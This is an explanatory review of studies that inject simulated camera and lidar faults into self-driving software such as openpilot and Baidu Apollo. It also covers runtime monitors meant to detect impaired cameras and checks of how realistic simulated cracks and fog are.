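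The rule of three also removes false objects that appear in a single frame. It does not help against a stain on the lens, which can produce the same false object in many consecutive frames.

A second sensor can catch the mistake, depending on how the software combines the two. If the car brakes whenever either the camera or the lidar reports an obstacle, it will still brake for a pedestrian the camera misses, as long as the lidar detects her. But it will also brake for either sensor's false detections. Requiring both sensors to agree removes most false alarms, but then the car won't brake for a pedestrian that either one misses. Real systems use more complicated rules, so testers have to run the whole system to find out how it behaves.

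### Two experiments from 2018

*AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2018) tested a convolutional network that had learned to drive by imitation and had no separate object detector. Jha and colleagues ran it in CARLA and injected faults into the images from its front camera. The faults were two kinds of random noise, an opaque obstruction, a transparent obstruction and water drops. They measured the share of drives that reached their destination in time and the number of traffic violations per kilometre. Violations included leaving the lane and driving on the kerb as well as collisions.

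With the faults, fewer drives succeeded overall, and the results varied more between scenarios. The paper presents these results as charts and gives no figure for any single fault. In another test, delaying the network's commands to the car by up to 30 frames significantly increased violations. Jha and colleagues equate 30 frames with 2 seconds, at 15 frames per second. A car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in that time, more than the stopping distance in the example above.

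The other study, *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh, 2018), tested version 0.4.2 of openpilot, Comma.ai's driver-assistance software, which steers, accelerates and brakes some ordinary cars. The tests ran in openpilot's own PC simulator. In each of five scenarios, the simulated car started at 60 mph (97 km/h) behind a slower or braking vehicle. A program checked for three hazards: getting too close to the vehicle ahead, braking to a full stop with nothing ahead, and leaving the lane.

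The faults did not start at random times. A hazard analysis first identified the situations in which a wrong command would be dangerous, such as closing in on a vehicle less than two or three seconds ahead. The program injected a fault only when such a situation arose and kept it active for as long as the situation lasted. Of 5,640 runs, 3,678 reached such a situation, and 1,316 of those led to a hazard. The study included radar and speed-sensor faults as well. For faults in the camera image, the results were:

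| Fault in the image | Runs in which the fault became active | Runs with a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 140 | 130 (93%) |
| Raised contrast | 139 | 78 (56%) |
| Mud or snow on the camera | 140 | 72 (51%) |
| Falling snow | 140 | 57 (41%) |
| Fog | 139 | 0 |
| Raised brightness | 140 | 0 |
| Blur | 126 | 0 |

The program drew blurred dark blobs, 5 to 50 pixels in radius, at random places in the image to imitate mud and snow on the camera.

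These percentages are weak evidence about openpilot's own vision software, which was not open-source, so Rubaiyat and colleagues wrote a substitute. It found lane markings by looking for steep edges, with a small neural network of ten hidden nodes. Rain streaks are thin, steep lines, which may be why rain did so much harm. The loop was also only partly closed, because the images came from a set of recorded road scenes, which the program shifted sideways as the simulated car drifted in its lane.

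In tests of openpilot's control software, when the program corrupted the lane positions that the vision module sends to the controller, 539 of 540 runs led to a hazard, usually the car leaving its lane. In some runs, the car then hit the vehicle ahead while trying to return. When the program instead corrupted the camera's estimate of the distance to the vehicle ahead, none of 557 runs led to a hazard, because the cruise control relied mainly on radar. Correct distances from the camera did not prevent hazards when the radar data was faulty.

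Openpilot also relied on a human driver to take over in an emergency. Across the five variations, its first alert came an average of 2.7 to 6.1 seconds before the hazard, more than the 1.8 seconds drivers typically need to react. But 402 of the 1,316 hazards (31%) came without any alert.

For comparison, Rubaiyat and colleagues also injected the faults at random times. Random timing did better over the same number of runs. It produced 1,634 hazards, 318 more than the guided method, because every random run contained an active fault. The team still concludes that the guided method covers hazards better, because 36% of its active faults led to a hazard, compared with 29% for random timing.

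### Camera and lidar together in Baidu Apollo

Neither of these systems used lidar, nor did the network in Secci and Ceccarelli's CARLA drives. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) examined Baidu Apollo, which companies already use in commercial self-driving services. Apollo processes camera images and lidar data with separate networks and merges the results, a step called sensor fusion.

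The FADE method simulates 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults. Seven of the camera faults are "active", meaning the sensor is damaged or malfunctioning, as with a cracked lens or a camera knocked out of position. The other nine are "passive" and come from outside the sensor, such as raindrops, mist or glare. The simplest fault models blend an effect into the finished image. For raindrops, the program draws slanted streaks at random positions and mixes the original pixels in each streak with random noise, according to how transparent the streak is.

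A car can crash in a simulation for reasons unrelated to the fault, so FADE runs every scenario twice:

1. Apollo drives the scenario with intact sensors. If it breaks a safety rule, FADE discards the scenario.
2. FADE injects the fault with several random settings and repeats the scenario with each.
3. A genetic algorithm improves the settings. It favours those that bring the car closer to a collision than in the intact run, and those that move the car further from its original path.
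4. A setting causes a safety violation if the faulty run breaks a rule that the intact run did not.
5. The fault counts as harmful in that scenario if more than five settings cause a violation.

Under the rules, Apollo commits a violation if it crashes, blocks other traffic, exceeds the speed limit, runs a red light or fails to reach its destination in time. Tian and colleagues report only the total number of violations, so readers can't tell whether a broken lens caused many collisions or mainly unnecessary stops.

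The test used 100 scenarios per fault, on highways, city streets and intersections, and Tian and colleagues repeated it ten times. These are the average numbers of violations:

| Camera fault | Violations | Lidar fault | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken lens | 34.2 | Tilted housing | 95.0 |
| Noise from the image signal processor | 33.3 | Displaced housing | 90.6 |
| Overexposure | 28.1 | Electromagnetic interference | 87.4 |
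| Covered lens | 25.8 | Rain, snow or mud on the surface | 85.8 |
| Blur | 25.0 | Signals from other cars' lidars | 78.6 |
| Mud spots on the lens | 24.9 | Strong light | 65.7 |
| Snow on the lens | 22.6 | Loss of laser beams | 60.8 |
| Raindrops on the lens | 10.2 | Circuit noise | 51.0 |
| Colour cast (white balance shift) | 9.4 | | |
| Ice on the lens | 2.7 | | |
| Dust on the lens | 1.8 | | |
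| Tilted or displaced camera | 0.6 each | | |
| Lens brightness change | 0.5 | | |
| Dirt inside the camera | 0.4 | | |
| Mist on the lens | 0.2 | | |

One intact run per scenario is a weak basis for comparison, because a violation that happens by chance in 1 run out of 20 probably won't appear in it. But chance alone can't explain the 25 to 34 violations for the worst camera faults, since mist, one of the harmless faults, went through the same procedure and produced almost none.

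The figures come from a search that deliberately looked for the worst version of each fault, within limits set by Tian and colleagues, so they are not failure rates. They argue that the search explores the settings thoroughly whatever the limits are, but it cannot test a mist thicker than the program allows. Apollo's tolerance of mist was therefore shown only for one range of simulated mist. Condensation did far more harm in Secci and Ceccarelli's drives, but they used a different fault model and different driving software.

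### What the lidar could and could not replace

Tilting or moving the camera had little effect, while doing the same to the lidar caused violations in almost every scenario. Tian and colleagues attribute this difference to how Apollo uses the two sensors. Apollo gets distances from the lidar and uses the camera mainly to classify objects, so the lidar can correct a small error in the camera's position, but the camera can't correct the lidar. Openpilot depended on its radar in much the same way. In both systems, the second sensor protected the car from camera faults because the software relied on it more than on the camera, and faults in that sensor did more damage.

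Lidar protected much less against faults that destroyed edges and outlines, such as a cracked lens or heavy noise. Violations from these faults typically occurred when something near the car changed speed or direction. Tian and colleagues report that the fused perception then missed or misclassified objects, even though the lidar was intact.

Traffic lights are a clearer case, because a lidar cannot measure their colour. With a reddish cast, Apollo mistook green lights for red and stopped at the intersection, holding up the traffic behind. With a yellowish cast, it mistook yellow lights for green and drove through when it should have stopped.

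Fusion also loses much of its value if the same weather affects both sensors. Raindrops on the lens alone caused 10.2 violations, while rain on both the lens and the lidar caused 38.7. Strong light that both overexposed the camera and saturated the lidar also raised violations significantly. FADE injects two faults together only if they have a common cause, because Tian and colleagues consider unrelated faults in both sensors to be rare.

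The study doesn't include a camera-only version of Apollo, so it is uncertain how much the lidar helped overall. Part of Apollo's tolerance of the faults could come from mild fault settings or a cautious planner.

FADE found more violations than an existing benchmark of camera and lidar corruptions, which Tian and colleagues ran in the same scenarios with the same search. Overexposure, for example, led to 28.1 violations, compared with 9.6 for the benchmark's brightness increase. They take this as evidence that FADE is more effective. It could equally mean that FADE's faults are stronger, which doesn't make them a better fault model if real glare is milder.

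### Repeating the failures with a real car

Tian and colleagues then tried to reproduce some of the violations with a small self-driving vehicle running Apollo 6.0 EDU. It had a 32-beam lidar and a 1920×1080-pixel camera. For each of five kinds of fault, they randomly picked one simulated violation from each of the experiment's ten repetitions. They did this five times, which gave up to 50 cases per fault.

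| Fault | How they created it on the car | Violations that occurred again |
|---|---|---|
| Covered lens | Paper over part of the lens | 60% |
| Mud spots on the lens | Coloured confetti on the lens | 62% |
| Tilted lidar | Turned the lidar by hand | 82% |
| Displaced lidar | Moved its mounting | 80% |
| Strong light on both sensors | Powerful flashlight above the front of the car | 92% |

The percentages that the paper calls the "AV failure rate" cover only cases that had already failed in simulation, after a search for the worst settings. The 60% for a partly covered lens is the share of those cases that failed again on the real car, not how often a car with such a lens fails. With 50 cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 46% to 72%.

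Even so, physical tests of this kind are rare, and most of the simulated failures did occur with real sensors, though about four in ten of the camera failures did not. The paper does not examine why, but one possible reason is that paper and confetti only roughly match the simulated pattern. Another is that, for safety, the team used cardboard boxes instead of vehicles and pedestrians, and a camera network that learned to recognise people may respond quite differently to a box.

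Tian and colleagues also did not use the physical car to test cases that were safe in simulation, so they would have missed a fault that is harmless in the simulator but dangerous on the road. They don't describe driving the car with intact sensors either, so we can't tell how many of the violations would have happened without the fault.

### Injecting errors after the detector

All of these experiments process a camera image at every step. *A Causal Probabilistic Framework for Perception-Informed Closed-Loop Simulation of Autonomous Driving* (Fei, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) argues that rendering images and running the real perception software takes too much computing for the huge numbers of variations that regulators and safety-rating organisations increasingly expect. The alternative is to skip the image and inject the mistakes into the list of objects the detector would have produced.

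A 1280×720 colour image contains about 2.8 million values, whereas a list of 20 road users with ten properties each contains 200. The simulator already has the true list, so a small program can imitate a detector's mistake by deleting a pedestrian, moving a car or adding an obstacle that does not exist before passing the list to the planner.

The program needs a rule for choosing the errors, and a perception error model derives one from data. Engineers compare the output of a real perception system with the true objects and work out, for example, how often it misses a car at each distance. During the simulation, the model draws errors at random with the same frequencies. The result depends on the data, since a model built from clear-weather recordings can't reproduce the errors that smoke causes.

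Whether a mistake causes a crash depends heavily on how long it lasts, so a model of the detector's errors needs more than their frequency. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 20% of frames. If the model draws each frame independently, the chance of missing her in ten particular frames in a row is 1 in 10 million. But real misses tend to come in runs, because the smoke or the wet lens is still there in the next frame. If a miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the overall rate can still be 20%, but the chance of ten misses in a row is 1 in 13. At ten frames per second, a car going 50 km/h travels 14 metres in that time. Two models with the same miss rate could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same car.

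Some error models may also be unable to produce a false object because they start from the objects that are really there, as Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) point out in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*. Their program can inject six kinds of error, which they call hallucinations, into the object list. They tested it at a single simulated intersection without traffic lights, where a self-driving car had to find a gap between five vehicles coming from the left at up to 54 km/h. They did all 18,356 runs on an ordinary laptop, including 8,695 with no injected error.

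| Injected error | Odds of a collision compared with no injected error |
|---|---|
| One vehicle missing | 5.2 times |
| All vehicles missing in one sector of the view | 4.9 times |
| Vehicles shown in the wrong direction | 2.5 times |
| One vehicle that does not exist | 2.2 times |
| Outdated positions | 1.8 times |
| Vehicles shown at the wrong distance | 1.5 times (compatible with chance) |

About 1% of runs without an injected error ended in a collision. When the injected error was a missing vehicle, the risk rose to roughly 6%. This estimate treats odds as probabilities, since the two are almost the same at such low rates.

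Positions that were 0.29 seconds old did not significantly change the odds of a collision, but positions that were 0.58 seconds old tripled them. In 0.58 seconds, a vehicle at 54 km/h travels 8.7 metres, about two car lengths.

Errors that lasted for the whole run multiplied the odds of a crash by 3.9, compared with 2.3 for errors that came and went. The real difference is probably much larger, because most of the runs assigned a permanent error never had one. A random draw at the start of each run decided whether the error would occur, with a probability of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%, so on average only 18% of these runs contained an error. If the rest crashed at the normal rate, about 15 to 20% of the runs that did contain an error must have ended in a collision. The intermittent errors were also extremely short. The program drew again every 14.5 milliseconds, so even at the highest setting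 a missing vehicle reappeared after 29 milliseconds on average, well before the next frame of a ten-frame-per-second camera. Condensation on a lens behaves much more like the permanent error.

Some results apply only to this intersection. Turning the perceived positions 25° to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.2, while turning them to the left had no significant effect. Removing or inventing the third vehicle in the line reduced the odds to about a quarter of normal. Nascimento and colleagues attribute such differences to the direction and timing of the traffic.

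Their method doesn't depend on any particular sensor or detector, so testers can use it to find out which mistakes a planner tolerates before they choose a camera. For the same reason, it can't show what condensation would do. The tester decides that a vehicle will go undetected, and the program doesn't connect that decision to the state of the lens. A planner may pass every test with one missing vehicle and then fail on the road because a wet lens hides three at once.

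Fei and colleagues, from Volvo Cars, the research organisation TNO and the software company Zenseact, try to supply this connection with a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. One chain starts with the contrast between an object and its background, subtracts the contrast lost to fog, drops on the lens and scratches, adds the sensor's noise, and ends with the probability that the detector misses the object. Another follows the loss of sharpness, which makes objects appear larger or smaller, so the detector places them at the wrong distance. A third covers two vehicles that overlap in the picture and that the detector reports as one. At each time step, the program reads the weather and the true positions from the simulator, calculates the probabilities and uses them to alter the object list at random. According to the abstract, this exposes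 risks that a simulation with ideal sensors misses.

Fei and colleagues base the model's links on physics and engineering assumptions. They present the model as a proof of concept and have not yet calibrated it with a dataset. For the contrast chain, they use experiments and rules of thumb to assume that a detector needs a brightness difference of at least three times the noise, and that six times is normally enough.

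Whether a detector needs a brightness difference of three or six times the noise can decide the outcome of a test. The pedestrian from the second section wears a dark coat that differs from the wall behind by 75 brightness levels in clear air. With sensor noise of 5 levels and fog with a visibility of 50 metres, the difference falls to six times the noise at 15 metres and to three times at 27 metres. A car at 50 km/h needs 21 metres to stop, so it stops in time if the detector works down to a ratio of three, but hits the pedestrian at about 31 km/h if the detector needs a ratio of six. Running the real detector on foggy images would show which limit applies, but would use the computing that the method was meant to save. A few hundred such images might be enough to calibrate the model for thousands of runs that need less computing.

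## Can the car tell that its camera is impaired?

A car that detects a wet lens early can slow down before its detector misses anyone. A runtime monitor looks for such problems by checking, during driving, whether the car's perception output is reliable. Tesla's cars, for example, have software to detect degraded camera visibility.

Injected faults are useful for testing monitors because the tester has a clean copy of each frame and knows which frames are corrupted and which ones the detector got wrong. According to *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021), a group at the car-parts maker Valeo generated artificial dirt for its work on soiled lenses because a real drive can't supply the same image both dirty and clean.

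### Image, activations or output

*Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021) sorts monitors by whether they inspect the input image, the network's internal activations (the numbers its layers pass to one another) or the network's output.

An input monitor measures properties of the picture, such as its sharpness. Engineers can develop it separately and combine it with any detector. But *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) points out that this independence makes it hard to predict which images a particular detector will get wrong. If one detector works in light fog and another doesn't, the monitor gives both the same warning.

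An activation monitor compares the network's activations with those that normal images produce. It is specific to one network, so engineers may have to retrain it when they replace the detector.

An output monitor checks the detector's output for implausible results, such as a box with an impossible shape or a pedestrian who vanishes from the middle of the road between two frames. It is of little use when the detector misses everybody, because the list of objects is then empty, as it would be on an empty street.

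### A monitor that makes the detector more cautious

Kees, Hoemann and colleagues (2026) built a four-step input monitor that adjusts the detector to the quality of each image (*Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems*).

1. The program calculates 12 numbers for the image, including its brightness, contrast, sharpness and share of overexposed pixels.
2. A normalizing flow, a small neural network that also works in reverse, converts these into 12 new numbers, z. It has learned from the driving images in BDD100k, a public dataset from the US, to make the new numbers follow a bell curve around zero for normal images.
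3. The program calculates the log-likelihood L = log|det J| − ½‖z‖² − 6·log(2π), where det J measures how much the flow stretches or compresses the numbers near this image. A high L means that images of similar quality were common in training.
4. The detector's confidence threshold becomes ½ + ½·tanh(0.15·(L − 33)), with an upper limit of 0.7.

At an L of 36 or more, the detector reports only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.7. The threshold falls to 0.5 at an L of 33, 0.29 at 30 and 0.08 at 25. At an L of 33, the car would therefore ignore a pedestrian detected with a confidence of 0.35, but at 30 it would react.

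Kees and colleagues injected darkness, noise, dirt, blur, lens flare and a rolling-shutter fault into five images at ten intensities, and the monitor responded to all six. When they replaced the 12 numbers with features from a general image-recognition network, the monitor could not reliably detect any of the six. They suggest such features describe what an image shows rather than its quality.

They then combined the monitor with a YOLOv11 pedestrian detector. Compared with a strict fixed threshold of 0.7, average recall per image rose from 42.8% to 47.4%, and precision fell from 99.6% to 98.4%. Because 33 is roughly the median L of the training images, the new threshold is also lower for at least half of all normal images. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would also have found more pedestrians, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from judging image quality.

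The monitor also gave images from CARLA a much lower likelihood than real ones, with hardly any overlap. A tester who used it unchanged in a CARLA simulation would get warnings on clean frames. Retraining it on rendered images would solve this, but the tested monitor would then differ from the one in the real car.

### Unusual images and wrong detections

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that many researchers test monitors for the wrong ability. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor detects unusual images, but a network can handle an unusual image correctly and still make mistakes on normal ones. Safety depends on detecting those mistakes, whether or not the image is unusual. They call this out-of-model-scope detection, where a network's scope is the set of inputs it handles correctly.

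Suppose a car records 10,000 frames with pedestrians in them, and condensation affects 500. The monitor flags 95% of the affected frames and only 2% of the normal ones, which looks excellent. These are invented numbers:

| | Detector missed someone | Detector found everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Condensation | 200 frames, 190 flagged | 300 frames, 285 flagged |
| Normal image | 600 frames, 12 flagged | 8,900 frames, 178 flagged |

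The detector made mistakes in 800 frames, and the monitor flagged 202 of them (25%). It missed the rest because most of the mistakes happened in normal images. Even a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor, one that flags every frame with condensation and no others, would flag only 200 of the 800.

This result depends heavily on the share of corrupted frames in the test. If the tester injects condensation into half of the 10,000 frames and the detector's error rates stay the same, the perfect OOD monitor catches 86% of the mistakes. A test with many injected faults can therefore make a monitor look much more useful than it would be on the road.

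Guérin and colleagues tested whether detecting unusual images also catches an image classifier's errors, using 27 sets of unusual images and two networks for each. They used the known labels to simulate a perfect OOD monitor, which flags every unusual image and no others. On images of classes the network had never learned, the monitor missed more than 7% of the errors in over half of the experiments. It did worse on brightened, blurred or pixelated images, the closest match to camera faults, and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly. When they compared six real monitors, the ranking depended on whether the task was to find unusual images or wrong answers. The images were small photographs and pictures of house numbers, so the percentages don't carry over to driving, but the difference between detecting unusual images and detecting errors does.

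The definition of "unusual" is also partly arbitrary. In one example, brightening the images reduced the network's accuracy by about 13%, but it still classified more than 80% of them correctly. Nothing in the data determines whether those images count as out-of-distribution (OOD), whereas a wrong answer is easy to define if the tester has the ground truth.

### The case for flagging unusual images

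The same table also supports OOD detection. The detector missed someone in 40% of the frames with condensation and in about 6% of the normal ones. Slowing down is sensible in all 500 affected frames, including the 300 in which the detector found everyone, because the water will still be there in the next frame. An impaired image may also cause errors in the networks that find lanes and traffic lights, and a monitor trained on one detector's mistakes doesn't cover those errors.

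Out-of-distribution (OOD) monitors need no examples of failures, so they might catch a fault that nobody thought to inject. Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception*, want such monitors to trigger a safe fallback. Some methods look fairly dependable. *A Unified Benchmark for Out of Distribution Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems* compared monitors on three weather transformations and four kinds of deliberate attack. The monitors that measure how far an image is from the training data in the network's internal features did best overall.

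Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors do less well with camera faults. *On the Robustness of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Camera-based Systems* (2024), a study from Johannes Kepler University Linz, tested them under sensor degradation, lens contamination, bad weather and motion blur, and found intrinsic weaknesses in all of them. Even changes to single pixels, like those in an ageing image sensor, could noticeably alter their performance. A single dead pixel made no measurable difference to the driving network in Secci and Ceccarelli's tests, so a monitor may be more fragile than the system it protects. For *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), Baek, Park and colleagues took 202,000 pictures with a real camera under varied lighting and camera settings. Existing OOD detectors didn't cope with those changes either.

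### Training a monitor on damage or on mistakes

Two studies from 2026 look for something more specific than unusual images. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) trained an activation monitor to respond to image damage and ignore the content of the scene. The monitor learned to give similar codes to different pictures with the same damage, such as the same blur followed by the same noise, and different codes to pictures with different damage. An image's score is the distance between its code and the average code of clean images.

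The AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen damaged image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 50%. With the YOLOv10 detector, the monitor reached an AUROC of 88.6% for the mildest synthetic damage and 97.1% for the most severe. The best general OOD method reached 65.9% and 86.2%, respectively, and the best measure based on the detector's own confidence reached only 77.7% for severe damage.

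Results were weaker in real weather. On one set of road recordings, the AUROC was 69% for heavy snow, 77% for dense fog and 79% for heavy rain. Adding synthetic weather to the training data raised these scores to 72%, 82% and 87%. Becker and colleagues don't claim to predict the detector's mistakes, so Guérin and colleagues' objection still applies.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a monitor directly on a detector's mistakes. They ran the YOLOv8 detector on about 64,000 everyday photographs of people and labelled an image unsafe if the detector missed anyone. Their monitor compares the detector's activations with a description of the image from DINO, a large general-purpose vision network. If the two don't match, the monitor rejects the image.

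The test used 2,693 new photographs, with the threshold set so that the monitor raised false alarms on 5% of safe images. Without the monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people. It found 84.5% in the images that the monitor accepted, compared with about 65% in those accepted by three general out-of-distribution (OOD) methods. Much of this advantage probably comes from training on labelled mistakes, which the OOD methods did not use. A simpler version of the monitor with the same labels and both networks' features reached 83.7%.

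In pictures of rain, snow and fog, the figure rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. In their conclusion, Zimmermann and colleagues claim 85% on unfamiliar kinds of images as well, but their results table gives an average of 34.2% for these, most of which are drawings, paintings and other artwork.

People in rejected images are still on the road, though. The accepted images can't contain more detected people than the whole set, so the rejected images must have contained almost a quarter of all the people, or more. A car has to respond safely when it rejects an image, but the study doesn't test how, or measure how much delay the second network adds.

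### False alarms

At ten frames per second, a detector that raises false alarms on 5% of safe images would raise one every two seconds on average. The car could wait for ten flagged frames in a row before reacting, but that takes a second. Waiting also removes fewer false alarms than it would if they occurred independently, because they tend to come in runs, for example while the car drives toward a low sun.

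Most of a monitor's alarms can be false, even if false alarms are rare, when camera impairment is rarer still. Suppose the camera becomes impaired once in 100 hours of driving and the monitor raises a false alarm once in 10 hours. Ten of every eleven alarms are then false, and a human driver soon learns to ignore them. If the car reacts automatically, each false alarm causes a needless slowdown or stop. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, describe this as a trade-off between accepted performance and the handling of out-of-distribution images. A stricter monitor catches more bad images but also rejects more usable ones.

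### How early a warning must come

Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, tries to warn before the detector fails. A network estimates the strength s of 12 faults in each image, from 0 to 1, and combines them into a health score:

H = (1 − s₁)^k₁ × (1 − s₂)^k₂ × … × (1 − s₁₂)^k₁₂

The exponent k is larger for faults that Aher considers more dangerous. For example, at a strength of 0.3, a covered lens (k = 1.84) gives a health score of 0.52, while fog (k = 1.30) gives 0.63. Multiplying the terms lets one severe fault bring down the whole score, whereas averaging them would hide that fault.

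Aher increased each fault in steps of 0.1 and compared the strength at which the monitor gave a warning (H below 0.8) with the strength at which a YOLOv8 detector lost 20% of its average precision. For the seven faults that caused such a loss, the warning came 0.47 strength units earlier on average, with leads ranging from 0.1 for motion blur to 0.9 for image compression. But the monitor also warned about the other five faults, for which the detector never lost 20%, so part of the lead comes from a tendency to warn even when detection has not suffered that much. The 0.9 lead for compression is also suspicious. It requires a warning at a strength of 0.1 or less, where Aher's own formula gives a health score of at least 0.92, which counts as healthy.

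A tester can convert a lead from strength units into seconds only by knowing how fast the fault grows. If condensation builds up steadily over a minute, a lead of 0.47 units is 28 seconds. If smoke thickens over two seconds, the same lead is 0.9 seconds, and if mud covers the lens between two frames, there is no lead. Slowing gently from 50 to 30 km/h, at 2 m/s², takes 2.8 seconds, which is longer than the lead for smoke. Testers therefore need to inject faults that grow at realistic speeds and measure how many seconds of warning the car gets before it can no longer stop in time.

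### What the car can do after a warning

Slowing down is the natural response to fog, smoke or light condensation, which shorten the distance at which the detector finds people. At 30 km/h, the car in the stopping-distance example needs 9 metres to stop instead of 21. A lower speed helps much less if a patch of mud blocks the same part of every image, because a pedestrian can stay hidden behind it until the car is very close.

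The car can also rely more on radar or lidar, though Apollo's failures at traffic lights and in rain show the limits of this approach. Kees and colleagues keep using the camera and accept more false detections, but they note that a car that treats every bad image as a possible pedestrian would never drive.

Cleaning or heating the camera's window removes mud or condensation, though washer fluid can briefly make the picture worse. Neither helps with smoke or a damaged image sensor, so the monitor has to identify the fault as well as raise an alarm. Aher's monitor identifies the type of fault, but its 12 types don't include dead pixels or a misaligned lens.

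Handing over control works only if a driver is paying attention and has time to understand the situation. A driverless taxi has nobody to hand over to, so its last resort is to stop. Pulling over is safer than stopping in the lane, but the car has to find a clear space at the roadside, possibly with the camera that has just failed. If it stops in its lane in thick smoke, the next driver may see it too late.

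## Do simulated faults affect detectors as real ones do?

A test with simulated condensation is useful only if real condensation would affect the detector in a similar way. It might not, since about four in ten of Tian and colleagues' simulated camera failures didn't recur on their physical car. Engineers can check whether a simulated fault looks real, or whether the detector makes the same mistakes on it as on a real one. The first check is easier, but an image that looks real may still cause different mistakes.

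### Looking real and acting real

People and detectors are sensitive to different errors in a simulated image. In the fog example from the second section, a dark coat 30 metres away differs from the wall behind it by 12 brightness levels. If a simulation reduced that difference to 9, most viewers wouldn't notice, but a detector close to its detection limit could miss the pedestrian. A sky of the wrong colour would make the image look unrealistic to a viewer, but a pedestrian detector makes little use of the sky.

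*A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) assesses how its simulated fog looks separately from its tests of detectors. People compared the fog with fog of the same visibility from an older dataset and preferred the new version, especially in the distance and in the sky. The study also notes that researchers have no widely accepted numerical measure of how realistic fog looks.

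General measures of image quality poorly predict how a network will behave on simulated images. The slides *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Stocco, 2024) summarise a study in which Stocco and Lambertenghi used two kinds of generative model to make simulator images more realistic. They compared 13 measures of image quality with the behaviour of two networks, the YOLOv3 vehicle detector and the DAVE-2 steering network. Measures that compare a single image with its real counterpart had weak or negligible correlations with the networks' behaviour, and the two best reached 0.30 at most. For several, the correlation had the wrong sign, so an image could score as more realistic while the network's errors on it got worse. However, a measure restricted to the object class relevant to the task reached a moderate correlation.

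Comparing the detector's scores is a more direct check, but the scores can match even when the detector misses different objects. Suppose a detector finds 80 of 100 pedestrians in real fog and 80 of the same 100 in simulated fog. If the 20 it misses in real fog are far away and the 20 it misses in simulated fog are nearby, the two fogs give different results for 40 pedestrians. Testers can discover this only with paired images, which show the same scene under the real fault and the simulated one.

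### Cracked glass

In *Fractured Glass, Failing Cameras* (2026), Prabhakar, Girnar and Kusari ran two trials with real glass before simulating cracks in the glass in front of a camera. Indoors, they broke sheets of tempered glass with a small hammer and photographed a stationary vehicle through them. Even slight scratches were visible in the pictures, and a sheet with several fractures could blur almost the whole image.

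For the outdoor trial, Prabhakar and colleagues placed a small camera behind a coin-sized crack in a windshield while a vehicle and a pedestrian moved through the view. In an extended version of the paper, they report that the YOLOv8 detector missed the vehicle in most frames and made a false detection in almost every frame. It found the pedestrian only intermittently and sometimes classified the person as a surfboard. In one frame, its confidence in the vehicle was higher through the crack (0.92) than in a clean image (0.75). The trial covered only one crack and they give no miss rate, but the results leave little doubt that a real crack can ruin detection.

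The simulation creates a crack in six steps.

1. The program scatters 10,000 points at random across the glass and connects neighbouring points into a mesh of triangles.
2. It chooses a random impact point and a random direction for the blow.
3. It passes stress on to the neighbouring points. Each receives σ·cos θ, where σ is the stress at the impact point and θ is the angle between the blow and the direction to the neighbour.
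4. The crack follows the edges with the highest stress until the stress falls to a set limit.
5. A minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that connects all the heavily stressed points, completes the pattern.
6. The program calculates how brightly the crack reflects light, blurs it because the glass is far out of focus, and blends it into the image.

If the stress at the impact point is 500 units and the limit is 300, a neighbour 30° away from the direction of the blow receives 433 units and can crack, while one at 60° receives 250, which is too little to crack it. The whole process takes about 1.6 seconds, compared with roughly 20 hours for the closest existing physics simulation. It is faster partly because its formulas describe the light that the crack reflects, but not how broken glass bends the light passing through it from the street.

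To compare the simulated cracks with real ones, Prabhakar and colleagues collected 65 pictures of broken glass from a stock image website. They made 10,000 versions of these by shifting, flipping and cropping them, then overlaid the results on the same driving images they had used for the simulated cracks. The scores below are AP at an overlap of 0.5. The detector for BDD100K uses a transformer network, and the one for KITTI is YOLOv8.

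| Dataset | Class | No crack | Photographed cracks | Simulated cracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | Pedestrian | 66.5% | 54.3% | 26.0% |
| BDD100K | Car | 80.4% | 70.1% | 56.8% |
| BDD100K | Truck | 62.0% | 52.8% | 52.0% |
| KITTI | Pedestrian | 25.6% | 69.7% | 17.8% |
| KITTI | Car | 59.0% | 50.7% | 57.7% |
| KITTI | Truck | 12.4% | 3.6% | 3.8% |

On BDD100K, the simulated cracks lowered the detector's pedestrian AP by 40 points, more than three times as much as the photographed cracks did. On KITTI, the simulated cracks were too mild for cars, lowering AP by about 1 point, compared with 8 for the photographed ones. Only the results for trucks agree well. Making all the simulated cracks fainter wouldn't correct this, because it would bring the BDD100K scores closer together but push the KITTI car scores further apart.

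### How can a crack improve detection?

Photographed cracks raised pedestrian AP on KITTI from 25.6% to 69.7%, which is the strangest result. Prabhakar and colleagues relate this to the windshield trial, where the detector's confidence in a vehicle rose because the crack gave the vehicle a clearly defined edge. This may explain a single frame, but it poorly explains a whole dataset. AP also rose from 6.8% to 33.9% at a strict overlap threshold of 0.75, and a randomly placed line should not make boxes fit people more tightly. On BDD100K, photographed cracks instead lowered pedestrian AP.

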